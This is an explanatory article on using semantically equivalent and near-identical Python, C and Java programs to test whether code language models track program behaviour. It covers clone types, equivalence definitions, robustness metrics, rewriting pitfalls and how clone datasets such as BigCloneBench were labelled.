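# Testing Whether Code Language Models Understand Functionally Equivalent Programs: Semantic Code Clones as a Robustness Benchmark

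## What code clones are and why equivalent programs can test understanding

A code language model is a neural network trained on large collections of source code and ordinary text to predict how a piece of text continues. Programmers use these models to write, explain, repair and translate software.

A model that does these jobs well might be tracking what a program does when it runs, or it might be matching the program's surface (its variable names, layout and familiar phrasings) against similar text from its training data. Ordinary benchmarks rarely distinguish the two, because the surface of ordinary code usually matches its behaviour. A function called `sort_list`, for example, nearly always sorts a list. To distinguish them, a tester needs pairs of programs in which either the surface or the behaviour changes while the other stays fixed. Software engineers have been classifying such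 pairs, called code clones, for more than two decades.

A code clone is a pair of code fragments that are similar in text, structure or behaviour. Interest in clones was originally practical, because a programmer who copies a faulty function copies the fault too, and whoever repairs one copy may never learn of the other. A clone detector is a program that labels a pair of fragments as clones or not. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, counted at least 184 published tools and techniques for finding clones, in a literature search that stopped at 2017.

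### Four types of clone

Researchers sort code clones into four types, which a small Python function can illustrate. The function takes a list of integers and returns the sum and count of the even ones.

```python
def even_stats(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    return total, count
```

A copy that differs only in layout and comments is a Type-1 clone. A Type-2 clone may also differ in names and in literal values, the constants written into the code:

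```python
def even_stats(values):
    s = 0
    n = 0
    for v in values:
        if v % 2 == 0:
            s += v
            n += 1
    return s, n
```

In a Type-3 clone the differences reach whole statements, which the copy may add, drop, change or move. Here the two declarations at the top have swapped places, with no effect on the result:

```python
def even_stats(xs):
    count = 0
    total = 0
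    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    return total, count
```

A Type-4 clone shares the original's behaviour, while its code looks dissimilar. Many Python programmers would write the function this way in the first place:

```python
def even_stats(xs):
    evens = [x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0]
    return sum(evens), len(evens)
```

The last version is a trap. It differs from the original by a single operator, and it sums and counts the odd numbers:

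```python
def even_stats(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 != 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    return total, count
```

For the list [1, 2, 4], the original returns 6 and 2, while this inequivalent twin returns 1 and 1. The table shows the token overlap between each version and the original, ignoring order. Tokens are the names, keywords, operators, numbers and punctuation marks.

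| Version | Lines shared (of 8) | Tokens shared (of 34) | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed (Type-2) | 0 | 23 | yes |
| Reordered (Type-3) | 8 | 34 | yes |
| Different style (Type-4) | 1 | 20 | yes |
| One operator changed | 7 | 33 | no |

Any method that judges by shared text will rank the twin far above the Type-4 clone, and above the plain renaming too, which makes these pairs useful as a test. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) applies this principle in a benchmark of Python program pairs. Where possible, it makes the equivalent programs differ more in wording. Five of its six kinds of inequivalent pair keep nearly every token and change, for example, a `+` to a `-` or an `and` to an `or`. The sixth kind pairs each program with five randomly chosen others and supplies about two thirds of the inequivalent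 pairs, so the close twins are a minority.

### The disputed border

Types 1 and 2 have precise definitions. Svajlenko and Roy call the other two "fuzzy" because there is no agreed minimum for how much text a Type-3 clone must share, or how much behaviour a Type-4 clone must share. BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java clones, instead groups clones by how much syntax they share. *BigCloneEval*, which describes a tool for testing clone detectors on that collection, gives the bands: very strongly Type-3 from 90% similarity up to 100%, strongly Type-3 from 70% to 90%, moderately Type-3 from 50% to 70%, and a merged class, "Weakly Type-3 or Type-4", below 50%.

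The percentage depends, however, on whether lines or tokens are counted. The list-comprehension version of `even_stats` shares one line in eight with the original, which would put it well within the lowest band. But it shares 20 of 34 tokens, or 59%, which makes it a moderate Type-3 clone.

Papers disagree about which changes make a clone Type-4. Svajlenko and Roy give converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop as an example of how Type-4 clones arise, and Maveli and colleagues also classify it as Type-4. But Saini, Farmahinifarahani and colleagues (2018), in *Oreo*, show a pair that differs only in this way and in a number type, and label it very strongly Type-3, the category closest to a renaming. Moving a statement amounts to one deletion and one insertion, so it fits Type-3, yet Svajlenko and Roy mention reordering under Type-4. So one paper's score "on Type-4 clones" may come from much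 easier pairs than another's.

Clones with little common text occur in practice. In *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?*, Wagner et al. (2016) ran detection tools over 2,800 Java and C programs from coding contests, where many people solve the same problem independently. Fewer than 16% of the pairs of programs that solved the same problem had any syntactic overlap.

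### What functional equivalence means

Two programs p and q are functionally equivalent if they give the same output, p(x) = q(x), for every x in the set X of admissible inputs. Equivalent programs can use different algorithms, run at different speeds, and be written differently.

Whether two programs are equivalent can depend on X, the set of admissible inputs. Käfer, Wagner and Koschke (2018), in *Are There Functionally Similar Code Clones in Practice?*, showed developers two Java methods that reverse a string. The methods agree on every string, but given `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, one returns `null` and the other crashes. They are therefore equivalent only if X excludes `null`. The two versions of `even_stats` have a similar problem. The loop and the list comprehension always agree on whole numbers, but they can differ on very large floating-point numbers, because recent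 versions of Python's built-in `sum` correct for rounding errors and the loop does not.

A definition of equivalence must also specify what counts as output. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,400 program pairs, defines equivalence separately for each kind of code. For programs that run on graphics processors, two results count as the same if they differ only by rounding. For assembly code, only the contents of named output registers matter. For contest solutions, the programs must give the same output for every input that the problem statement allows.

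No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program A and input i, whether A stops when run on i. For any such A and i, we can write a function that runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns `even_stats(xs)`. This function is equivalent to `even_stats` exactly when A stops on i, because otherwise it never returns. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore be used to determine whether A stops on i for every A and i, which Turing proved impossible.

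A person or a program can still determine whether many particular pairs are equivalent. One input on which the outputs differ proves inequivalence, but proving equivalence requires an argument that covers every input, and matching tests don't provide one. For example, the twin of `even_stats` agrees with the original on the empty list and on [2, 3, 5, 6], where the evens and the odds each sum to 8 and there are two of each. Benchmark builders therefore run their variants on many inputs and in some cases prove them equivalent.

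Equivalence is a much stricter relation than solving the same kind of task, and clone research has mostly studied the looser one. Saini and colleagues say that clone detection looks for similarity, even when it compares behaviour. Their example of a Type-4 clone pairs a loop that lists the numbers from a start to a stop with a recursive function written for the same task. If the start is larger than the stop, the loop returns an empty string, but the recursion begins past its stopping point and keeps calling itself. Wagner et al. prefer the term "functionally similar clones" because the established definition of Type-4 requires the same computation and they wanted to include near matches.

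The wording of the question matters for the same reason. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, asked language models whether two pieces of code "perform a similar task". A careful programmer could fairly say that `even_stats` and its twin do, but would have to say that they are not equivalent. Several well-known clone datasets use the looser standard for their labels, so a model's answers on them are only indirect evidence of whether it can judge equivalence.

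### Robustness and sensitivity

A test of whether a model follows a program's behaviour has to measure both robustness and sensitivity. A robust model gives the same correct answer when the code's form changes but its behaviour doesn't, so in the running example it recognises all three rewritten versions as equivalent to the original. A sensitive model changes its answer when the behaviour changes, so it recognises that the twin is not equivalent.

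A model can get every rewritten version right without reading the code by always answering "equivalent", and it can catch every non-equivalent twin by always answering "different". A benchmark made only of clones therefore cannot distinguish a model that always answers "equivalent" from one with real skill. Zhang and Saber (2024), in *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 300 pairs of each clone type, and every pair was a clone. Their results show which clones the models missed, but not how often the models would have called non-clones clones.

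EquiBench has 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs in each of its six categories, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The inequivalent pairs also have to be hard. If the two programs are unrelated, a model can tell they are inequivalent just by noticing that their texts have little in common. EquiBench's inequivalent pairs of graphics-processor code come from different programs. Its inequivalent pairs from programming contests are harder because each contains one solution that the judges accepted and one that they rejected for the same problem.

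Failures are also stronger evidence than successes. If a model is right about the original and wrong about the renamed copy, and would repeat those answers if asked again, the names must have affected its answer even though they are irrelevant to the question. A model that is right about both may have seen both versions in training.

### Precision, recall and F1

Clone detection studies mostly report three numbers. Precision is the share of pairs labelled as clones that really are clones. Recall is the share of real clones that the detector found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would. With TP for clones correctly labelled, FP for non-clones labelled as clones and FN for clones missed:

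F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a test set has 200 pairs of programs, half of them clones. A detector labels 75 pairs as clones, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/75, or 0.80, its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its F1 is 120/(120 + 15 + 40), or 0.69. A rule that labels all 200 pairs as clones has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 200/300, or 0.67. The two F1 scores are almost equal, although the detector classifies 145 pairs correctly and the rule only 100. F1 does not count correctly rejected non-clones, so it is a poor measure of sensitivity.

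Some published detectors behave much like this rule. Xu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on code they had rewritten without changing its behaviour. On BigCloneBench, two of them, ASTNN and xASTNN, still found about 99.8% of the clones, but they also labelled about 98.6% of the non-clones as clones. Their F1 was 88.6%. These figures imply that roughly four fifths of the test pairs were clones, so labelling every pair a clone would have earned about the same F1.

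### Accuracy and consistency

A model can have the same accuracy on original programs and their rewritten variants even if the rewriting changes many of its answers. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on each set. The number of questions it gets right on both versions could be anywhere from 60, if the two sets of errors don't overlap, to 80, if it misses the same questions both times.

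To see the difference, one has to compare the results for each question under both conditions. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code that describes computer hardware, sets out measures for this. Let N be the number of questions, B the number answered correctly on the originals, and R the number answered correctly on both versions. Let L be the number that go from correct to wrong, and G the number that go from wrong to correct. Conditional robustness is R/B, the share of originally correct answers that remain correct. The flip rate is (L + G)/N. In the example, conditional robustness could range from 75% to 100%, and the flip rate from 0 to 40%.

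When Xu and colleagues rewrote BigCloneBench pairs for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, its F1 rose by only 0.31 points, from 40.60% to 40.91%, but its answers changed from right to wrong on 3.50% of the pairs and from wrong to right on 4.00%. That rise was specific to one run. Over three independently generated sets of rewrites, the model's F1 fell by 1.58 points on average.

In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) found a wider gap with much lighter edits. They gave nine open-source models programs to fix, summarise or translate, and changed only the spacing or the style of the names, such as `sortedList` to `sorted_list`. Averaged over the models, no change of naming style moved accuracy by as much as one point, yet about 9% of the affected answers flipped between correct and incorrect. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling cannot explain the flips.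 They call this flip rate "sensitivity", and lower is better, which is the reverse of the sense given above. They count only the programs that a rule alters. Many rules leave part of a benchmark unchanged, and including those programs would make any model look steadier than it is.

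## How equivalent programs are made and checked

A benchmark builder can collect equivalent programs by different people, or rewrite one program into equivalent versions. Rewriting lets the builder control what changes, and so can help trace a model's failure to a particular kind of edit. Either a fixed rule, such as "rename every local variable", or a language model can do the rewriting.

Many rules meant to preserve a program's behaviour can change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 such rules from 28 publications. They obtained code for 39 of the rules, ran each one on C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and checked up to 20 results per rule by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. One bad result was enough to exclude a rule, so some of the 23 may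 work most of the time. The other 16 may also be faulty, because a rule that fails on one function in twenty has a 36% chance of passing twenty checks.

### Renaming

Renaming is the most common rewrite, and 25 of the 28 publications rename variables. A consistent renaming replaces a name wherever it refers to the same thing and leaves other uses of the same word unchanged. Consistently renaming `xs`, `total`, `count` and `x` in `even_stats` produces a Type-2 clone.

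How the new names are chosen affects what the test measures. Hort and colleagues list synonyms, numbered placeholders, random strings and adversarial selection, in which an algorithm searches for names that change the model's answer. Replacing `count` with a placeholder such as `VAR_1` removes a clue about what the variable holds. A synonym such as `tally`, which a thesaurus or a language model can supply, preserves that clue. An adversarial name may suggest the wrong meaning. Because the search keeps the names that hurt the model's performance most, its failure rate describes the worst case, and ordinary renaming will usually have a smaller effect.

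The new name must be unused throughout the old one's scope, the part of the program where the old name has the same meaning. Renaming `count` to `total` would merge two variables into one. Clashes with built-in names are easier to miss. If `evens` becomes `sum` in the list-comprehension version, the last line calls a list as a function and the program crashes.

Parameter names also matter to the code that calls the function. Python lets a caller write `even_stats(xs=[1, 2, 4])`, which works on the original but fails on the Type-2 clone shown earlier, whose parameter is `values`. The two functions are equivalent only for callers who pass the list by position. Names can also appear in the text around the code. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tests tools that revise Java code in response to a reviewer's comment, and it applies each renaming to the comment too, because otherwise the comment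 could ask for a change to a variable that no longer exists.

### Reordering statements and adding dead code

Two neighbouring statements can trade places if neither affects the other. Let R(s) be the set of things that statement s reads and W(s) the set of things that it changes. Exchanging s and t is safe if

W(s) ∩ R(t) = ∅, R(s) ∩ W(t) = ∅ and W(s) ∩ W(t) = ∅,

provided that neither statement can raise an error or jump elsewhere. In `even_stats`, `total = 0` and `count = 0` meet these conditions. `total = 0` and the loop don't, because the loop reads `total`.

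The hard part is filling in R and W correctly. Many solutions to programming contests begin like this:

```python
n = int(input())
k = int(input())
```

These two declarations cannot be swapped, even though they look independent, because each call to `input` takes the next line of the input. Swapping them would give `n` and `k` each other's values. A check that looks only at variable names will miss this, so the rewriting framework of Xu and colleagues, which has 51 rules, checks the side effects of evaluating a statement as well as its dependencies.

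Dead code never runs or produces a result that nothing uses. Inserting it creates a Type-3 clone, and the inserted code must usually have no side effects and introduce only new names. Five of the publications that Hort and colleagues collected nevertheless add print statements, which preserve equivalence if the benchmark compares return values but not if it compares printed text.

Even code that never runs can change behaviour. Here is the list-comprehension version with a dead branch at the top:

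```python
def even_stats(xs):
    if False:
        sum = 0
    evens = [x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0]
    return sum(evens), len(evens)
```

This version crashes on every list. Python treats a name as local to a function if the function assigns to it anywhere, even in a branch that can't be reached. So `sum` no longer refers to the built-in function, and it has no value when the last line calls it.

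### Converting loops and branches

A `for` loop in C or Java has three parts in its header: a starting step, a condition and an update. Here is the core of `even_stats` in C, with a `continue` statement that skips odd numbers:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (xs[i] % 2 != 0) continue;
    total += xs[i];
    count++;
}
```

The standard conversion moves the starting step in front of a `while` loop and puts the update at the end of the body:

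```c
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (xs[i] % 2 != 0) continue;
    total += xs[i];
    count++;
    i++;
}
```

On the list [2, 4], the `for` and `while` loops both give 6 and 2, but on [1, 2, 4] the `while` loop never finishes. In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the update and then to the condition. In a `while` loop it jumps straight to the condition, so `i` stays at 0 and the program keeps reading the number 1. Replacing `continue` with `{ i++; continue; }` fixes this. Xu and colleagues require a conversion to keep the update on this path, and they skip loops whose control flow their tool can't handle.

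Converting branches can also change what a program does. If a loop contains an `if` with a `break` inside it, the `break` ends the loop. When a rule turns that `if` into a `switch`, the `break` ends only the `switch`, and the loop continues. Swapping the two halves of an `if` requires negating its condition, and the obvious negation can be wrong. For example, replacing `a < b` with `a >= b` is unsafe because both are false when either value is NaN, the floating-point marker for an undefined result, so only `!(a < b)` is safe.

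Python's `for` loop has no update statement that the conversion could lose, but rewriting it as a `while` loop over positions makes the function accept fewer kinds of input. The original `even_stats` accepts a generator, which produces its items one at a time. The converted version needs the input's length, which a generator doesn't have.

### Rewriting by a language model

All these rules keep the original algorithm, and Xu and colleagues leave alternative algorithms outside their framework. Turning the loop in `even_stats` into a list comprehension requires either a rule for that exact pattern or a new version written by a person or a language model.

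*GPTCloneBench* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2023) took functions from SemanticCloneBench, an earlier collection of clones, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write variants in the same language and in other languages. The benchmark, built from 79,928 generated pairs, contains 37,149 semantic clones, 20,770 cross-language clones and 19,288 "false semantic pairs" in Java, C, C# and Python. The false semantic pairs are Type-1 and Type-2 clones, called "false" only because their code is too similar to count as semantic clones. A test that used them as its inequivalent pairs would wrongly label renamed copies as different programs.

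Roy, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the potential of large language models*, checked a random sample of the raw output: 15,000 pairs in the same language and 12,000 across languages. They used NiCad, a tool that compares code as text, to remove 4,379 same-language pairs that were more than 75% similar. Two students then read each remaining pair and judged whether both fragments gave the same output for the same input. Disputed pairs went to other students, and then to three postdoctoral researchers. The judges accepted 9,321 same-language pairs (62.14% of that sample) and 10,950 cross-language pairs (91.25%).

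The 62% understates how often GPT-3 preserved behaviour because it counts near-copies as failures. The judges accepted 88% of the 10,621 pairs that reached them, so they considered about one rewrite in eight wrong.

The judges may have rushed. The paper reports about 212 hours of work by the nine judges in its body, but 158 in its abstract. The first round alone took two readings of each of 22,621 pairs, so if 212 hours is the total for all nine, a reading averaged at most 17 seconds. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.70 and 0.77 for same-language pairs in the first round and between 0.52 and 0.58 for the disputed pairs in the second.

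In an example from the same paper, a Python function computes a person's age by moving the birthday into the current year, with a special branch for people born on 29 February. GPT-3's version just compares the month and day with today's. The two functions agree on every date, including 29 February, but a quick reading can miss that they differ when the caller passes a `datetime`, which is a date with a time attached. The original crashes when it compares that value with a plain date, while GPT-3's version returns the age. The pair is equivalent only if `datetime` values are not admissible inputs, and the code doesn't specify whether they are.

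The 75% cut-off also lets in pairs that share most of their lines, which would be Type-3 under BigCloneBench's bands. A test on these "semantic clones" may therefore be easier than a test on true Type-4 clones.

### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating a program into another language and then back again. The translator has to rebuild the program from a version that has lost some of the original's habits, and the result may look quite different. The full procedure has six steps:

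1. Run the original program p on its tests, and drop it if it fails any.
2. Ask a language model to translate p into another language, showing it the code but not the tests.
3. Compile and run the translation q on the same inputs, and drop it if its outputs differ from p's.
4. In a new session, show the model only q and ask for a version in the original language. A model that can still see p can copy it.
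5. Run the new program p′ on the tests and on extra inputs, and drop it if it ever disagrees with p.
6. Measure how much text p and p′ share, and drop near-copies.

Only p and p′ enter the benchmark, so step 3 saves work but isn't essential.

Suppose `even_stats` goes through JavaScript. JavaScript has no tuples, the fixed groups of values that Python functions often return, so the translation would naturally end with `return [total, count]`. A translator who sees only the JavaScript could reasonably write this:

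```python
def even_stats(xs):
    total, count = 0, 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
            count += 1
    return [total, count]
```

The function now returns a list instead of a tuple, and in Python the list [6, 2] does not equal the tuple (6, 2). A test that compares the whole result will catch this error, but one that unpacks the two numbers first will not. The code is also nearly a copy of the original, so it would not be a Type-4 clone even if it returned a tuple. Translating code into a language with similar loops and back tends to reproduce the same loop.

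Arithmetic causes faults that are harder to notice. The Python expression `(a + b) // 2` rounds down, but its natural translation into C, `(a + b) / 2`, rounds towards zero, and a translator converting that back to Python may write `int((a + b) / 2)`. The two Python versions agree on small non-negative numbers, but for a = −3 and b = 0 the original gives −2 and the round-trip version gives −1. The round-trip version also loses precision on very large integers, because `/` in Python produces a floating-point number.

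Tests have to catch all this, and they can be faulty too. *ACT* (2025), a pipeline that makes training data for code translation, derives its first tests from the original source so that mistakes in the translation can't affect them. *QiMeng-MuPa* (2025), which trains models to translate between C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for graphics processors, reports common defects in tests written by models. Some tests pass arguments of the wrong type and don't compile, and others give an array the wrong length and crash. Such defects can cause a correct clone to be rejected.

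The intermediate language can also be English. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent describes a source file without seeing its tests, a second stage regenerates the file from the description, and the original tests score the result. The benchmark has eleven files, each of which had to pass its own tests before use. Because a model might remember a public file, the experimenters also checked for word-for-word recitation and found none. A description gives the model more freedom in rewriting the code than a translation does, but it is also more likely to omit a detail that the program's behaviour depends on.

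Filtering keeps only the programs that the model translated correctly in both directions. This biases the benchmark, in a way that no test reveals, towards programs that the model already handles well, and probably towards ones that similar models handle well.

Renaming, reordering and back-translation could each be applied to the same original program to make a series of clones from Type-2 to Type-4. Existing series cover parts of that range. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025), which studies methods for detecting a model's training data, uses Types 1 to 3. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), a study of translation from C to Rust, arranges its edits in six levels, from comments and indentation up to decision logic. Results from a full series would be hard to interpret, because rules do the renaming and reordering, while a language model does the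 back-translation. Lower scores on the back-translated programs could come from their greater distance from the original or from some of them not being equivalent to it.

### Layers of validation

Most of the faulty rewrites above would get past at least one kind of check.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability conditions | The surrounding code meets the rule's requirements | A requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the order of two `input` calls |
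| Parsing | The new text is grammatical | Almost anything: every faulty version in this section parses |
| Compilation | Names and types fit together | The `while` loop that never finishes compiles without complaint |
| Differential testing | Both versions agree on the inputs tried | Other inputs: the same loop is correct whenever all the numbers are even |
| Proof | Both versions agree on all admissible inputs, within a mathematical model of the language | The model, the set of inputs or the definition of output may not match the real program |

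How thoroughly a benchmark's builders can check equivalence depends on the data. Xu and colleagues rewrote Java and C programs from contests and online judging sites, which are complete and can be run. All 557 Java programs that compiled before rewriting still compiled afterwards. The researchers then generated six inputs per program and kept those on which the original finished normally with repeatable output. They could compare 383 Java programs on 1,821 inputs, and 782 of 1,000 sampled C programs on 3,461 inputs. They found no differences between the original and rewritten programs on these inputs.

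Zero failures among the 782 C programs is good evidence that the rules preserve behavior. If those programs are a fair sample, the true share of programs whose behavior the rules change is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to inputs like the ones generated for the tests, and each program got fewer than five on average. The tests also excluded inputs that crash the original program, so they didn't check whether both versions crash alike. The Java methods in BigCloneBench come without the classes they depend on, so the researchers could only parse the 5,742 methods they had changed, not run them.

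*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) calls a ready-made test suite an "(incomplete) semantic specification" of the program. Mutation testing can show how incomplete the suite is. *ACT* makes many copies of the translated code, each with a single bug in a different place, and runs the tests on each copy. If a copy passes, the tests have probably missed something, and the pipeline revises them. For `even_stats`, this process would show that the inputs [] and [2, 3, 5, 6] are inadequate, since the odd-summing twin passes on both.

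Another approach is to allow only edits that are equivalent by construction. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (2025) makes edits that a known source-level transformation would undo. For instance, constant folding replaces an expression such as `2 * 5` with its value, so it would undo an edit that changes `10` to `2 * 5`. No tests are necessary if the transformation is correct and the edit respects its conditions, but the 23 failures that Hort and colleagues found show that these are big assumptions.

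A proof of equivalence doesn't depend on a choice of test inputs, but it still holds only for a specified set of inputs. For example, a proof about `even_stats` on lists of integers doesn't apply to lists of floating-point numbers.

### Making twins that behave differently

A single small edit is the usual way to make an inequivalent copy of a program. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Code Large Language Models* negates a comparison, replaces an arithmetic operator, or removes a conditional or a definition.

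An edit meant to introduce a bug can leave a program's behavior unchanged, so the edit alone doesn't determine the label. In Python, the remainder of a whole number divided by 2 is always 0 or 1, so changing `x % 2 == 0` in `even_stats` to `x % 2 < 1` produces a clone, while changing it to `x % 2 != 0` introduces a bug. A benchmark that labeled both edited programs as non-equivalent would mark a model wrong for correctly identifying the clone.

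To confirm that two programs differ, the builder runs both until some input gives different outputs, and stores that input with the pair. If no such input turns up, it is safest to drop the pair, since its true label is unknown. The "different" labels in a test-based benchmark are more trustworthy than the "same" labels, because one failing test on an admissible input proves that two programs differ, while passing tests don't prove that they are equivalent. When a model labels two supposed clones as different, the pair is therefore worth rechecking before the answer is marked wrong.

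Twins that loop forever need extra care, since a time limit doesn't show whether a loop is endless or just slow. The faulty `while` loop would make an excellent twin because programmers really make this mistake. The builder can show that it never ends, because after one pass over the number 1 every variable has the same value as before.

The size of the edit can also reveal the answer. If every twin differs from the original by one token and every clone differs by dozens, a model can score well by labeling near-copies as not equivalent. This is easy to fix by renaming the variables in half of the twins and including some clones with only a tiny edit, such as `x % 2 < 1`.

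### Auto-SPT: having a model write the rules

Asking a model to rewrite each program separately is expensive, and each answer may contain a new mistake. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) instead had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invent the rewriting rules and write programs that apply them. Each of these programs treats every input the same way, without further calls to the model.

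The method has three stages. In the first, the model sees five Python programs and a list of the rules so far, and has to propose a new rule that fits all five. This produced 20 rules with names such as "Cyclic Variable Rotation with Lambda Chaining". In the second, the model writes 20 candidate implementations of each rule, and the researchers keep the one with the highest reward:

R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ))

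Here T(xᵢ) is the rewritten version of program xᵢ. A is 1 if that version passes the unit tests and 0 otherwise. L is a clone detector's distance between xᵢ and T(xᵢ), from 0 for a certain clone to 1 for a certain non-clone. A large distance can therefore make up for failed tests. An implementation that always preserves behaviour and achieves a distance of 0.3 scores 0.3, while one that breaks half the programs and achieves 0.9 on the rest scores 0.45.

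The third stage chains rules. A search starts from one program, applies every rule, discards results that fail the tests, keeps the five that the detector scores as most distant from the original, and repeats this ten times.

Hooda and colleagues ran the search on Python contest solutions against four detectors. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are neural networks pretrained on code, and the other two detectors are built on embedding models, which turn text into vectors for comparison. As a baseline, the researchers used hand-written versions of four classic rewrites, including renaming variables and exchanging `for` and `while` loops. They also had Gemini write its own versions of those four. The table gives the average distance of the worst case each search found.

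| Detector | Four classic rewrites, hand-written | Same four, model-written | Same four, five model-written versions each | 20 new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

All four detectors rated programs rewritten with the new rules as far from their originals. Adding more versions of the same four rewrites had much less effect than adding new kinds of rewrite. Similarly, training CodeBERT on Gemini's versions of the four classic rewrites made it more robust to both those versions and the hand-written ones, but only slightly more robust to the 20 new rules.

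The paper also has a theorem that bounds the strength of a chain of rules by the diversity of the rule set, but the bound is trivial. The paper defines diversity as the largest distance the whole set can reach, divided by the average largest distance it can reach with one rule left out. Removing a rule can't increase that distance, so the ratio is at least 1, and so is the bound, which is a product of such ratios. The distance never exceeds 1, so the bound holds for any set of rules.

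Correctness is the weaker side of the work. Out of 1,000 programs, each new rule successfully rewrote between 11 and 840, meaning that it changed the program and the result still passed its tests. Across the 20 rules, that averages 6.6 successful rewrites per program. Yet the paper states that at least nine rules apply to each program. If both figures describe the same programs, at least a quarter of the rewrites failed their tests. Gemini's versions of the classic rewrites were less dependable than the hand-written ones in three cases out of four. For example, Gemini's renaming succeeded on 760 programs and the hand-written version on 989.

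The tests remove only the candidates that fail on the tested inputs. The search tries up to 920 candidates for each program and keeps the most distant, and a candidate that passes the tests despite changed behaviour has a good chance of being distant. Any remaining errors are therefore likely to be concentrated among the selected candidates. Running these on new inputs would show how many there are.

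### The objection that rewritten code looks unnatural

Programmers rarely write `5 + 0` for 5 or add an empty loop that never runs. Several of Auto-SPT's rules, such as "Probabilistic Control Flow Injection with State Preservation", sound like methods for hiding what a program does. A fair objection is that failure on such code shows only that a model is unused to strange code, which matters little to people who want help with ordinary software.

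A model's failure rate on obfuscated programs doesn't predict its failure rate on a company's code, and searching for the worst case widens the gap between the two rates. Researchers interested in everyday use therefore choose realistic edits. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* uses only edits with real-world relevance, such as adding typing errors to comments or translating comments into German and back.

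It is weaker as an argument about understanding. A rewritten program is still an ordinary program in the same language and follows the same rules of execution. Someone who understands `even_stats` will read it more slowly when it contains `x % (3 - 1) == 0`, but will not conclude that it does something else. Strange code also occurs outside research. Hooda and colleagues point out that real programs go through minification, which shortens names and removes spacing, and through compiler optimisation.

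The usual automatic measure of naturalness is the probability a language model assigns to the text, which is higher for text that resembles the model's training data. Filtering out unnatural rewrites with this measure would therefore remove the programs that best show whether a model follows the code or only recognises it.

The objection that rewritten code is unnatural hardly applies to renaming identifiers with sensible synonyms, swapping two declarations or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, since programmers do all of these every day. It does apply to inserted junk code, and most strongly to chains of rules that a search has picked for their effect on one detector. Rewrites by a language model usually look natural, but they come in the model's own style, which may be easier for that model and its relatives to process than for others. For the strangest rewrites, it helps to also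 test a twin, an equally odd-looking program that behaves differently. If a model labels both the clone and the twin as different from the original, it may only be reacting to the oddness. If it labels the clone as equivalent and the twin as different, it has followed the behaviour despite the oddness.

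## What collected clone datasets measure

Most research on clone detection has used programs that people wrote for their own purposes, which avoids the objection that rewritten code looks unnatural. Nobody can read millions of pairs to decide which ones behave alike, so the builders of the main datasets grouped programs by task and labelled any two programs from the same group as clones.

| Dataset | Contents | Rule for calling two pieces of code clones | Size |
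|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | Java methods from 25,000 open-source projects | Judges found the same functionality, one of 43, in both | 8,915,130 clone pairs, 288,367 non-clone pairs |
| OJClone | Students' C programs | Both solve the same one of 104 problems | 52,000 programs |
| Google Code Jam | Java programs from Google's programming contest | Both solve the same one of 12 problems | 1,669 programs |
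| SemanticCloneBench | Functions in Java, C, C# and Python from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers | Both answer the same question, and judges accepted the pair | 4,000 clone pairs |

### How the labels arise

*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) describes how BigCloneBench was built. The dataset's builders chose 43 common functionalities, such as copying a file or downloading a web page, and wrote 101 example functions for them. They then used keyword searches to find 77,933 candidate methods. Judges compared each candidate with a brief specification, such as "copies a file" for "Copy File", and accepted 15,290. A method could pass no matter how much other work it did.

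Every two accepted methods with the same functionality became a clone pair. "Copy File" has 3,084 accepted methods and six example functions, which make 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 pairs, or 54% of the clone pairs in the dataset. Each non-clone pair joins an example function to a method that the judges rejected. Nobody checked the pairs themselves, and Svajlenko and Roy, who helped to create the dataset, list this as a possible disadvantage.

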